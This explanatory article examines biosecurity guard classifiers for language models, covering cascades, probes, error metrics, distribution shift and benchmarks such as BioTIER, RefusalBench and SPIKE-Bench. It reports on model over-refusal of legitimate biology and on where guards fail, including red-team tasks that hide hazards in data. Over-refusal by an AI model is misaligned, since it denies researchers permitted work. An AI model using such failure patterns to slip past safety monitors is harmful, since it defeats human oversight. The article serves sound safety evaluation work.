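# Biological-harm benchmarks for language models and why guard models trained on them can fail on other requests

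## What a biosecurity guard model does and what distribution shift means

A biosecurity guard model is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system such as a chatbot and flags requests or answers that could help someone cause biological harm, so that the system can block them. It is separate from the large language model that writes the answers (the main model). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched on such guards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that, after testing, the company could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to people with a basic scientific education who wanted to build biological weapons.

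A guard model is trained on a prompt set, a collection of written requests, each labeled harmful or legitimate. Its builders usually test it on more requests from the same collection. The requests it receives after deployment come from other sources and may cover different subjects, fewer of them may be harmful, or the company may have changed its definition of harmful. Statisticians call this kind of difference a distribution shift, and it is a common reason that a classifier with a near-perfect published score does much worse in use.

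### Where the guard sits

The simplest guard is an input classifier, which checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer instead, and can stop it midway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first used one of each, then tried replacing both with a single exchange classifier. This checks the request, then keeps checking the answer together with the request as the answer is written, because some answers look harmless without the question. Human testers trying to break the two systems found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is roughly half the rate, though two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the new classifier used about 50% more compute.

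A guard can also work from inside the main model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Because the main model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes performed about as well as a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, a probe works only with the model it was trained for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), activation patterns differ between models, so the company trains new classifiers for each one.

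Most developers now use a cascade, in which a guard that needs little compute runs first and one that needs more checks some of the cases. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two cut-off scores. The system passes everything below the lower one, blocks everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent on, the error rate was lower than for the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's latest cascade screens all traffic with a probe and sends anything suspicious to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the first published version. For biology, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that only detects the topic, followed by a "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the answer with a written list of threats. Probes can also pause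 an answer while a second check runs.

In a cascade, the more thorough second stage checks only what the low-compute first stage flags, so the cascade can catch no more than the first stage does.

Developers also train the main model itself to decline some requests. This training changes how the model answers, whereas a guard can block an answer that the model gives. Kramár and colleagues add monitors because they judge that refusal training is not yet robust enough to rely on. OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately "to decorrelate our safeguards", so a request that gets past one should not be especially likely to get past the other. It also scores them separately. Without any guard, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for safe answers to severe biological requests, 0.970 for safe answers to dual-use ones, and 0.978 for not over-refusing benign ones. Anyone comparing published refusal rates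 has to check whether each figure measures the model, the guard or both together.

### Why biology is hard to guard

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate research and harm. In *BioTIER*, a set of test prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue that only a tiny fraction of biomedical knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, but that the boundary is gradual and much useful science lies close to it. A guard that judges requests by topic will therefore misclassify some of them. Vaccine developers, nurses and students, for example, all have reason to ask about dangerous viruses.

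Intent makes labelling harder still, because a scientist and someone planning an attack could ask many of the same questions, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out, and one request shows only a small piece of a project. For some requests, the text alone does not settle the right label. Marshall and colleagues deal with this by access level. Under their scheme, general users should get no help with the most dangerous material or with sensitive dual-use research, while verified researchers may get help with the dual-use research. OpenAI runs a similar programme for vetted life-science organisations. A guard that receives only the text cannot get every case right, however much training data it has, because the same request may warrant a block when it comes from an anonymous account and an answer when it comes from a known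 laboratory.

Developers have to decide whether they would rather block legitimate requests or miss harmful ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that this caused many false positives for legitimate users, and defends the choice by the harm misuse could cause. OpenAI's reasoning allows for some misses. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards.

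That argument is sound only if misses occur at random. If a guard missed one harmful request in ten at random, the chance of it missing ten in a row would be one in ten billion. But real misses tend to cluster, because a guard that fails on one request of an unfamiliar kind will probably fail on the next of that kind too. A single average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a guard gives.

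### Measuring a guard

A guard scores each request, and the system flags any request that scores above a threshold. For example, in a test with 100 harmful and 900 legitimate prompts, the guard might flag 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

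Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 90 of 135, or 67%. A third of the guard's flags are therefore false alarms, even though it flags only 5% of legitimate requests. Accuracy, the share of all requests labeled correctly, is less useful because a guard that never flagged anything would still score 90%, compared with 94.5% for this one.

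Recall and the false-positive rate are informative only together, since a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%. For the biology monitor of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% overall, 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on generated answers. These figures are more impressive because the test examples were deliberately difficult. But the table gives no false-positive rate, so we can't tell how much legitimate biology the monitor wrongly flags.

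Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more legitimate ones, so developers have to choose a balance. In their comparison of systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the guard refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates on a separate set of prompts, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. Both methods fit the threshold to one collection of requests, and the same threshold can produce quite different error rates on others.

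AUC measures the ranking of the scores without any threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the harmful prompt scores higher in 85,500 of them. (The name, short for "area under the curve", comes from the graph of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, since the area under that curve is the same number.)

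AUC is a poor guide to a guard's performance at any one threshold. Recall can only rise or stay level as the guard flags more, so a guard with 90% recall at a 5% false-positive rate could have an AUC anywhere from 0.855 (0.9 × 0.95) to 0.995. In practice, the bigger problem is that performance at a fixed threshold can change while AUC stays the same. If every score on a new prompt set were higher by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but false alarms at the old threshold could multiply.

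### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the request and y its label, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for legitimate. A prompt set is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which one can factor in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often each request occurs, P(y) is the share of each label, P(y | x) is the chance that a given request is harmful, and P(x | y) describes what harmful or legitimate requests look like. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in P(x, y) between two sources of data. A 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues compiled the names and definitions of the types of shift from earlier literature, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) formally defines the three main types.

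Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the builders trained a guard on short textbook questions about fermentation, and a brewery then starts pasting in ten pages of yeast records with a question at the end. These requests are just as legitimate, but they are unlike anything in the guard's training data. The shift would not affect the accuracy of a guard that had learned the correct rule for every possible request. A real guard has learned the rule only for the kinds of requests it was trained on, so both its recall and its false-positive rate can change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The change can also be local. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates shifts that affect the whole population from those that affect only some regions of it, such as a sudden run of questions about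 wheat diseases while everything else stays the same. An overall average can easily hide a local shift.

Under prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a university closes a few accounts that sent half of all the harmful requests. Students still ask the same kinds of questions about enzymes and cell culture, and the remaining harmful requests look like the earlier ones. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC stay the same because each depends only on what requests look like within the two classes, but precision falls. With 50 harmful prompts in the table above instead of 100, the guard raises 45 true and 45 false alarms, and precision drops from 67% to 50%. It falls much further on real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer. Prior shift is the easiest of the three to correct for. *Shift Happens* notes that if the new share of harmful requests is known, Bayes'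 theorem gives the adjusted probabilities.

Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same request gets a different label. A question about how potatoes store starch might be blocked under a policy that restricts nearly all biology but answered under a narrower one. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports a similar change for Fable 5, in which Anthropic, with advice from experts, rewrote the rules that separate permitted biology from restricted biology and then retrained the classifier. *Shift Happens* calls concept shift hard to adapt to because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way. For a guard model, the change is often known because someone wrote the new policy, and the hard part is relabelling the old prompts. Any recall or false-positive rate measured against the old labels is out of date once the policy changes.

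The three definitions can overlap. Suppose a written policy fixes the label of every request from its text. Removing half the harmful requests then changes P(y) and P(x) but not P(y | x), so it fits the definitions of both prior shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* removes this overlap by using the term covariate shift only when P(x | y) also changes. Now suppose the label depends on what the asker intends, and some question is equally common among harmful and legitimate requests. The probability that this question is harmful equals the overall share of harmful requests, which is 10% in the table and about 5% after the accounts close. P(y | x) has therefore changed even though the policy has not. Biology has many questions like this, so it helps to state whether the labels describe the text or the person asking.

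It is also not always possible to tell from the data which shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which traces covariate shift to Shimodaira in 2000, holds that under its assumptions the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior shift. A guard's operator may see from a log of unlabelled requests that something has changed, but finding out what has changed will usually require people to read and label a sample.

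### Why a random split reveals none of them

The standard test of a classifier is to shuffle one prompt set, train on most of it and test on the rest. Suppose the builders of the guard shuffle the 1,000 prompts of the table and set 200 aside. About 10% of the prompts in each part will be harmful, so P(y) is the same in both. P(x) is the same because the same people wrote both parts on the same topics, and P(y | x) is the same because one labelling rule covers both. Apart from chance differences, the test therefore includes none of the three shifts. Using a larger prompt set or repeating the shuffle, as in cross-validation, only gives a more precise estimate of performance on that one source. Removing near-duplicates is worth doing, but the remaining prompts still come from the same source.

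*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much worse probes do on datasets they were not trained on. Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including plainly harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless text. The AUC was 0.996 with shuffled cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test portions that some of the datasets provide. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUC fell to 0.912. Given one attack prompt and one harmless prompt, the probe ranked the pair wrongly about 4 times in 1,000 in the shuffled test and 88 times in 1,000 on datasets it had not seen. The prompts cover attacks in general, so the gap for a biosecurity guard may be larger or smaller. On the six datasets with official test portions, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

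## What the biological benchmarks contain and what each counts as harmful

To repeat Fomin's test for biology, a developer needs several labeled sets of biological requests from different sources. Only a few exist, and most of them appeared in 2026. The older, better-known biological benchmarks test what a model knows about dangerous subjects, not whether a given request should get an answer.

### Tests of knowledge

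The best known of these is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses a version with 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology. Experts wrote the biology questions by considering what someone would have to know at each stage of a hypothetical attack, from the first idea to building and testing an agent. Because they meant to publish the set, they removed sensitive material and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

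A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less conclusive, since the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Li and colleagues also intended the set as a test of unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, for which a lower score is better.

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory work. It measures how well a model can help troubleshoot dual-use virology methods, compared with human experts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites the test's best-known result, in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties. Other leading models of the time ranked between the 61st and 89th percentiles. It is hard to know how much practical help such a score implies. Marshall and colleagues point to a randomised trial in which models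 from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall benefit in the laboratory. However, many people in both groups failed to finish the work, which made any benefit harder to detect.

Labeling all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions as harmful would mislabel many of them. The benchmark excludes the most dangerous knowledge by design, and "The WMDP Benchmark" describes part of what remains as things that a low-skilled person can readily find online. A guard trained on those labels, with some ordinary biology questions added as legitimate examples, would learn to block textbook virology.

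The multiple-choice format is also wrong for training a guard model. Chatbot users rarely type a question followed by four options, and an exam question contains no project, purpose or request to do anything. If all the harmful examples had four options and the legitimate ones did not, the guard could reach a near-perfect score by detecting the layout.

A model's score on WMDP-Bio does not show that it would make a good guard. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares make this point about their own test of JEV, a commercial model that picks an answer at very low cost and so might look attractive as a first-stage filter. JEV answered 85.2% of the questions correctly, but none of them required it to judge whether a request was dangerous. Its score also depends partly on how the questions are presented. JEV's accuracy was 80.1% on 811 paraphrased questions, and it changed its answer on 10.6% of the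 original questions when the researchers rotated the options, compared with 2.4% when they repeated the question unchanged.

WMDP-Bio is still useful for its original purpose. Marshall and colleagues describe it as a widely used stand-in for malicious-use capability. A developer can use it to judge whether the main model knows enough to need a guard, but not how well the guard works.

### Sets of requests

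The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts about the misuse of bacteria. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues built it from a scheme of the tasks an attack would involve, including some that have little to do with biology (*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, 2025). They looked for prompts that a model could answer usefully and an ordinary search engine could not. Some versions leave the names of the bacterium and the place blank for the tester to fill in.

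In this benchmark, experts judge danger by rating the model's answers. Ackerman and colleagues ran a pilot on one open-source model, and 15 experts rated 942 of its answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept them, and how hazardous they would be if made public. The team discarded the refusals, about 8.1% of prompts, and a few useless answers in which the model had confused the bacterium Brucella with Brussels sprouts. It had deliberately kept refusals low to have answers to rate, so the 8.1% is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal refusal rate. The pilot used no labels for which prompts a system should refuse and no legitimate prompts for comparison. Guard model developers could take harmful examples from the set but would have to find legitimate ones elsewhere.

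RefusalBench starts from the needs of researchers. Its authors work at a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their concern is that a single refusal can stop an automated protein-design pipeline. The 141 prompts form 47 matched triples. All three prompts in a triple ask for the same job, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target, and the target differs. A fixed rule sets the risk tier:

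- In the benign tier, the target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- In the borderline tier, it comes from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- In the dual-use tier, it comes from an organism at level 4 or on the US list of select agents (pathogens and toxins under special legal controls), or the protein database UniProt tags it as a toxin.

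The benign prompts are therefore matched negatives, legitimate requests that resemble the riskier ones in topic and form. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference in length between the tiers, and report that no technical keyword occurs in only one tier. The match is still imperfect. In their sample triple, the prompts name different software, and the dual-use prompt describes its target in brackets as a select agent. A guard model could use that description to sort the triple correctly without assessing risk.

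The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so it is debatable whether a system should refuse them. For clear-cut cases, the researchers wrote 15 more prompts that each state a harmful aim, ask for usable instructions and have no protective purpose. They keep these prompts private and say a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of them.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks, most of which come with data files. The 61 routine tasks are adapted from published research, and each comes with a reference to a study in which it would have been relevant. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional. They look like ordinary research, but the attached data conceal a hazard that only analysis reveals, so a guard that receives only the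 typed request cannot detect it. The tasks came from a collaboration between LatchBio and American Wetware, two companies whose staff wanted to use AI for biology and kept running into refusals.

BioTIER has 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with PhDs and divided among the three access levels described in the previous section. Each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The top tier has 249 prompts on 17 themes that the experts connect with catastrophic harm. The middle tier has 149 prompts on 12 themes of dual-use research, and the bottom tier has 144 that any system should answer. Sixty of the bottom-tier prompts are close to the boundary, such as questions about how vaccines work or the history of arms control, and the other 84 cover ordinary subjects such as immunology and cell biology.

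The legitimate prompts are not individually paired with the harmful ones. They are generally shorter and more conceptual, so length alone partly predicts the label. The set also has 398 harmful prompts and 144 legitimate ones, whereas legitimate prompts far outnumber harmful ones in real traffic. Precision calculated on this set would therefore be much higher than in real use.

| Prompt set | Makers | Size | Form | What counts as harmful | Legitimate counterpart |
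|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | Ackerman and colleagues | 1,010 prompts | Open-ended questions and requests | No label in the pilot; experts rate the answers | None in the pilot |
| RefusalBench | Weidener and colleagues | 141 prompts, plus 15 to be refused | Protein-design requests written from templates | Tier depends on official lists and database tags; the 15 have an explicit harmful aim | 47 benign prompts that ask for the same jobs |
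| BioSecBench-Refusal | Wintermute and colleagues | 107 tasks | Multi-step tasks, most with data files | A hazard hidden in each of 46 tasks | 61 tasks from published research |
| BioTIER | Marshall and colleagues | 542 prompts | Single questions to multi-paragraph scenarios | Expert consensus on 249 top-tier and 149 middle-tier prompts | 144 prompts, 60 of them close to the boundary |
| SPIKE-Bench | Next section | Next section | Next section | Next section | Next section |

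SPIKE-Bench is in the table for completeness. The next section covers it together with the classifier built with it.

### Where the labels conflict

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sets out an access rule under which the correct label for BioTIER's 149 middle-tier prompts depends on who is asking.

A guard's score depends heavily on which users it is scored for. A guard that flags all 398 prompts in the top two tiers and none of the other 144 would have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% when scored for the public. For verified researchers, only the 249 top-tier prompts count as harmful, so the same guard would wrongly flag 149 of the 293 legitimate prompts, a false-positive rate of 51%.

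Marshall and colleagues suggest an intermediate policy, in which a developer could keep prompts that involve select agents restricted even for verified researchers. BioTIER tags these prompts, and the policy covers 92 of the 149 in the middle tier. That leaves 201 legitimate prompts, of which the guard flags 57, a false-positive rate of 28%. The guard and the prompts' text are the same under all three policies, so this is what the previous section called concept shift, and it can occur between two requests that arrive in the same minute.

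The benchmarks also classify similar requests differently. BioSecBench-Refusal counts designing small proteins that bind to a snake toxin as a routine task, because antivenom developers do similar work. RefusalBench includes similar design requests but puts them in its dual-use tier whenever UniProt tags the target as a toxin. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's live results page, *RefusalBench*, a higher refusal rate in that tier counts as better. A guard that learned from BioSecBench-Refusal to allow antitoxin work could therefore score lower on RefusalBench.

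Part of the reason is that the makers judge different things. RefusalBench assigns tiers by the target of the request, regardless of what the user wants to do with it. BioTIER's experts judge the information the user asks for. In BioSecBench-Refusal, whether a request counts as harmful depends on what the attached data contain. In the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, the danger depends on how good the answer is, so the same prompt could be harmless with a weak model and dangerous with a strong one.

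Which requests count as legitimate is no more settled. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that a developer may reasonably choose to refuse some of them. They note only that refusing such work is stricter than the practice of scientific journals, which published it. BioTIER applies a tougher standard, and its middle tier includes general methods of virus research. A developer who combined the two sets would probably have similar requests under opposite labels, and would have to choose one policy and relabel the prompts to fit it.

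Even within one benchmark, the choice of which prompts count as harmful can reverse the ranking of two models. Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Their paper measures recall as the refusal rate on the dual-use tier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of that tier and 3.8% of the benign tier, which gives a J of 0.13. The live page uses the same set of answers but measures recall on the 15 explicitly harmful prompts. Gemini refused 96% of those, which raises its J to 0.92. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.38 to 0.06, because it refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the explicitly harmful ones.

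### What each set found for whole systems

The results below are for whole AI systems, so they show how guards behave only where the researchers could separate a guard's refusals from the main model's.

Weidener and colleagues sent their 141 prompts to 19 models five times each. Strict refusals, in which the model declined or deflected the request, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Across all models, the strict refusal rate rose from 20.0% in the benign tier to 33.6% in the borderline tier and 41.8% in the dual-use tier. Another 15.8% of answers gave partial help with caveats. On the 15 explicitly harmful prompts, seven models refused every time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

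Anthropic's four Claude models refused 43.8% of benign, 93.1% of borderline and 100% of dual-use prompts, compared with 12.9%, 16.5% and 25.2% for all the other models. Almost all of Claude's refusals (99.8%) fell under the same reason code, as one would expect if a filter were issuing a few standard messages. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the figures as measuring Anthropic's whole service, including any guards.

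If so, the guards seem to have responded to the type of task as well as the target. Among benign prompts, which concern only human proteins, Claude refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign prompts, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Refusals of borderline prompts rose less, from 91.5% to 96.2%. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the stricter behaviour could not improve recall on those.

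These percentages are imprecise because each tier has only 47 prompts, each asked five times. The published confidence intervals treat the 235 attempts as independent, but repeating a prompt gives less information than asking a new one, so the correct intervals could be up to about twice as wide. Similarly, a model that refuses all 15 of the explicitly harmful prompts could still have a true refusal rate of about 80% on prompts of that kind.

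In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every configuration refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the red-team tasks. If a refusal is treated as a guard flagging a request as harmful, those configurations had lower recall than false-positive rates, which is worse than random guessing.

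The design of the set partly explains this. The red-team tasks deliberately avoid obvious warning words, while many routine tasks mention pathogens or toxins, so any system that reacts to vocabulary will rate the routine tasks as more harmful. The systems' incorrect ranking is still a real finding. Configurations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the same surface features trigger both kinds of refusal.

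The researchers in this study could also tell whether a refusal came from a filter or the model, because the companies' filters return recognisable messages. Filters caused most refusals. For GPT-5.5, they blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. When the researchers asked systems to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%. The increase hints that a model able to examine the data can find hazards a filter misses, but the filters blocked so many requests that the researchers had few such judgements to count.

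BioTIER covers the most models, 52 from ten developers. On the 398 prompts that a system should refuse to answer for the public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 10 of these prompts drew consistent refusals from every model. On the 144 prompts that a system should answer, most models answered more than 98%. The exceptions were mainly Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3% and Opus 4.7 at 78.7%.

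Marshall and colleagues report that these wrongful refusals cluster close to the risk boundary. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 prompts close to the boundary (38%) and 10 of the 84 on ordinary biology (12%). Opus 4.7 consistently refused 21 (35%) and 7 (8%) of the same prompts. Sonnet's 12% is still high for ordinary biology questions. Three of its ten refusals there were about protein engineering, out of only six prompts on that theme. This fits RefusalBench's finding that Claude often refused to help design harmless proteins.

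The misses also cluster by theme. One top-tier theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous, has 12 prompts, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. For each of the four strictest models, this theme accounts for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the model wrongly answered. Many developers may have overlooked this subject, or they may have considered it and decided that it was acceptable, in which case they disagree with the benchmark's label.

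BioTIER tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on 2 July, and the results suggest that a guard was added between the two tests. A filter outside the model produced none of the refusals in May but almost all of them in July. The refusal rate on the 398 prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of legitimate test prompts that the model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

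### Whether models keep their rank

If the sets measured the same thing, a model that refuses many prompts in one should refuse many in the others. The BioTIER and RefusalBench teams tested ten of the same models, all between April and June 2026. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused. In the first BioTIER column, a prompt counts as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten tries. I calculated these shares from the counts that Marshall and colleagues published. For the prompts that models should answer, they give only a range for several models.

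| Model | BioTIER, to be refused | RefusalBench, dual-use | BioTIER, to be answered | RefusalBench, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 100% | 24% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 100% | 21% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 100% | 11–14% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 100% | 11–14% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 82% | 2–5% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 88% | 0–2% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 17% | 0–2% | 4% |
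| Kimi K2.6 | 19% | 95% | 0–2% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 9% | 1% | 0–2% | 0% |

The models' order is fairly stable on the riskier prompts. The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Four of the ten models come from one company and probably share safeguards, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The similarity between the two sets is mainly that Claude refuses the most and Llama and Mistral refuse the least.

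The order mostly does not hold on legitimate prompts. The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.25, or 0.5 without Kimi K2.6, counting models with the same published range as tied. Sonnet 4.6 is the worst of the ten on BioTIER's legitimate prompts but only sixth-worst on RefusalBench's. GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of legitimate prompts in BioTIER, but 44% of routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal and 58% of benign prompts in RefusalBench. The false-positive rate from any one of these benchmarks would be a poor estimate for the other two. Much of the gap could be because most of BioTIER's legitimate prompts are conceptual questions, while the other two sets ask for detailed practical work.

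Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything in RefusalBench, including 91% of the benign prompts, but was among the more permissive models in BioTIER. Neither team explains the difference, which may be due to the prompts or the test conditions. Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same short instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant, then tried four other instructions on 36 of the prompts with five of the models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, but the companies' ranking by refusal rate stayed the same.

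Models' ranks can also change when the prompts stay the same. In May, Marshall and colleagues found that Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 80.2%, 67.2% and 45.5% of the prompts they should refuse. In July, with identical prompts and grading, the figures were 68.0%, 52.3% and 73.5%, so Gemini went from last of the three to first in about seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate barely changed. Two published scores for the same system may therefore differ because the prompts differ or because the developer changed the safeguards between the tests. Only tests run at about the same time can separate these two causes.

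## Why a classifier trained on one prompt set fails on another

A classifier learns whatever best separates the harmful prompts in its training set from the legitimate ones. It may learn to recognize danger, but it may also rely on length, phrasing or the names of certain organisms, which are often easier to learn. Training only corrects the classifier's mistakes, so once one of these features gives nearly every prompt the right label, further training changes little. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one prompt set but has nothing to do with harm. Fomin cites earlier examples in image recognition and language tasks, described by Geirhos and colleagues (2020) and McCoy and colleagues (2019).

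Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts in a training set are questions, compared with 5% of the legitimate ones, which are mostly instructions. A guard that flags every question will have a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% on that set. If half the prompts in each class of a second set are questions and half are instructions, both rates become 50%, and the guard is no better than guessing. In the earlier notation, with s for the shortcut, the guard's recall is P(s | y = 1) and its false-positive rate is P(s | y = 0). Both depend on how the makers of a set wrote or collected their prompts.

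A classifier can also fail for reasons other than shortcuts. Its training set may leave out whole subjects, follow a different labelling rule from the new set, or lack requests in the form the new ones take. Its threshold may no longer suit the new requests.

### The SPIKE-Bench case

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest biological example. Its benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, contains 631 requests for a language model to design a protein toxin. The team selected toxins from the UniProt database and used language models to turn each entry's description into a design request. A request counts as harmful because UniProt lists its protein as a toxin. For comparison, the team made 300 legitimate requests in the same way from non-toxic proteins.

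The benchmark was meant mostly for testing main models. Software checks whether each answer contains a plausible protein that it predicts to be toxic. Across 32 models, the share of prompts that produced such a protein ranged from 0% to 50.7%. Nobody made or tested these proteins in a laboratory.

To block such requests, the team trained an input classifier called BioSafe-Guard by fine-tuning BioLinkBERT-large, a 340-million-parameter language model pretrained on biomedical papers. For comparison, they fine-tuned BERT-large, which is the same size but was pretrained on general text. They trained both on the same 300 toxin-design and 300 benign protein-design prompts, none of them from the benchmark. The team also tested two general-purpose guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, without further training.

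The table shows results with Google's Gemini-3-Flash as the main model. The exam is the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. XSTest contains harmless requests that use alarming words.

| Guard | Toxin-design requests refused | Benign protein-design requests refused | Biology exam score | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 1.8% | 94.0% | 0.4% |
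| BERT-large | 97.5% | 0.7% | 55.5% | 0.4% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% | 11.3% | 94.0% | 2.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 28.2% | 9.3% | 94.0% | 4.4% |

For the four guards, the column on benign protein design counts only the guard's own blocks.

BERT-large did very well on requests like those in its training set. It caught 615 of the 631 toxin-design requests and blocked two of the 300 benign ones, compared with 624 and three for BioSafe-Guard. These results gave no sign that it would cut the exam score by 38.5 points.

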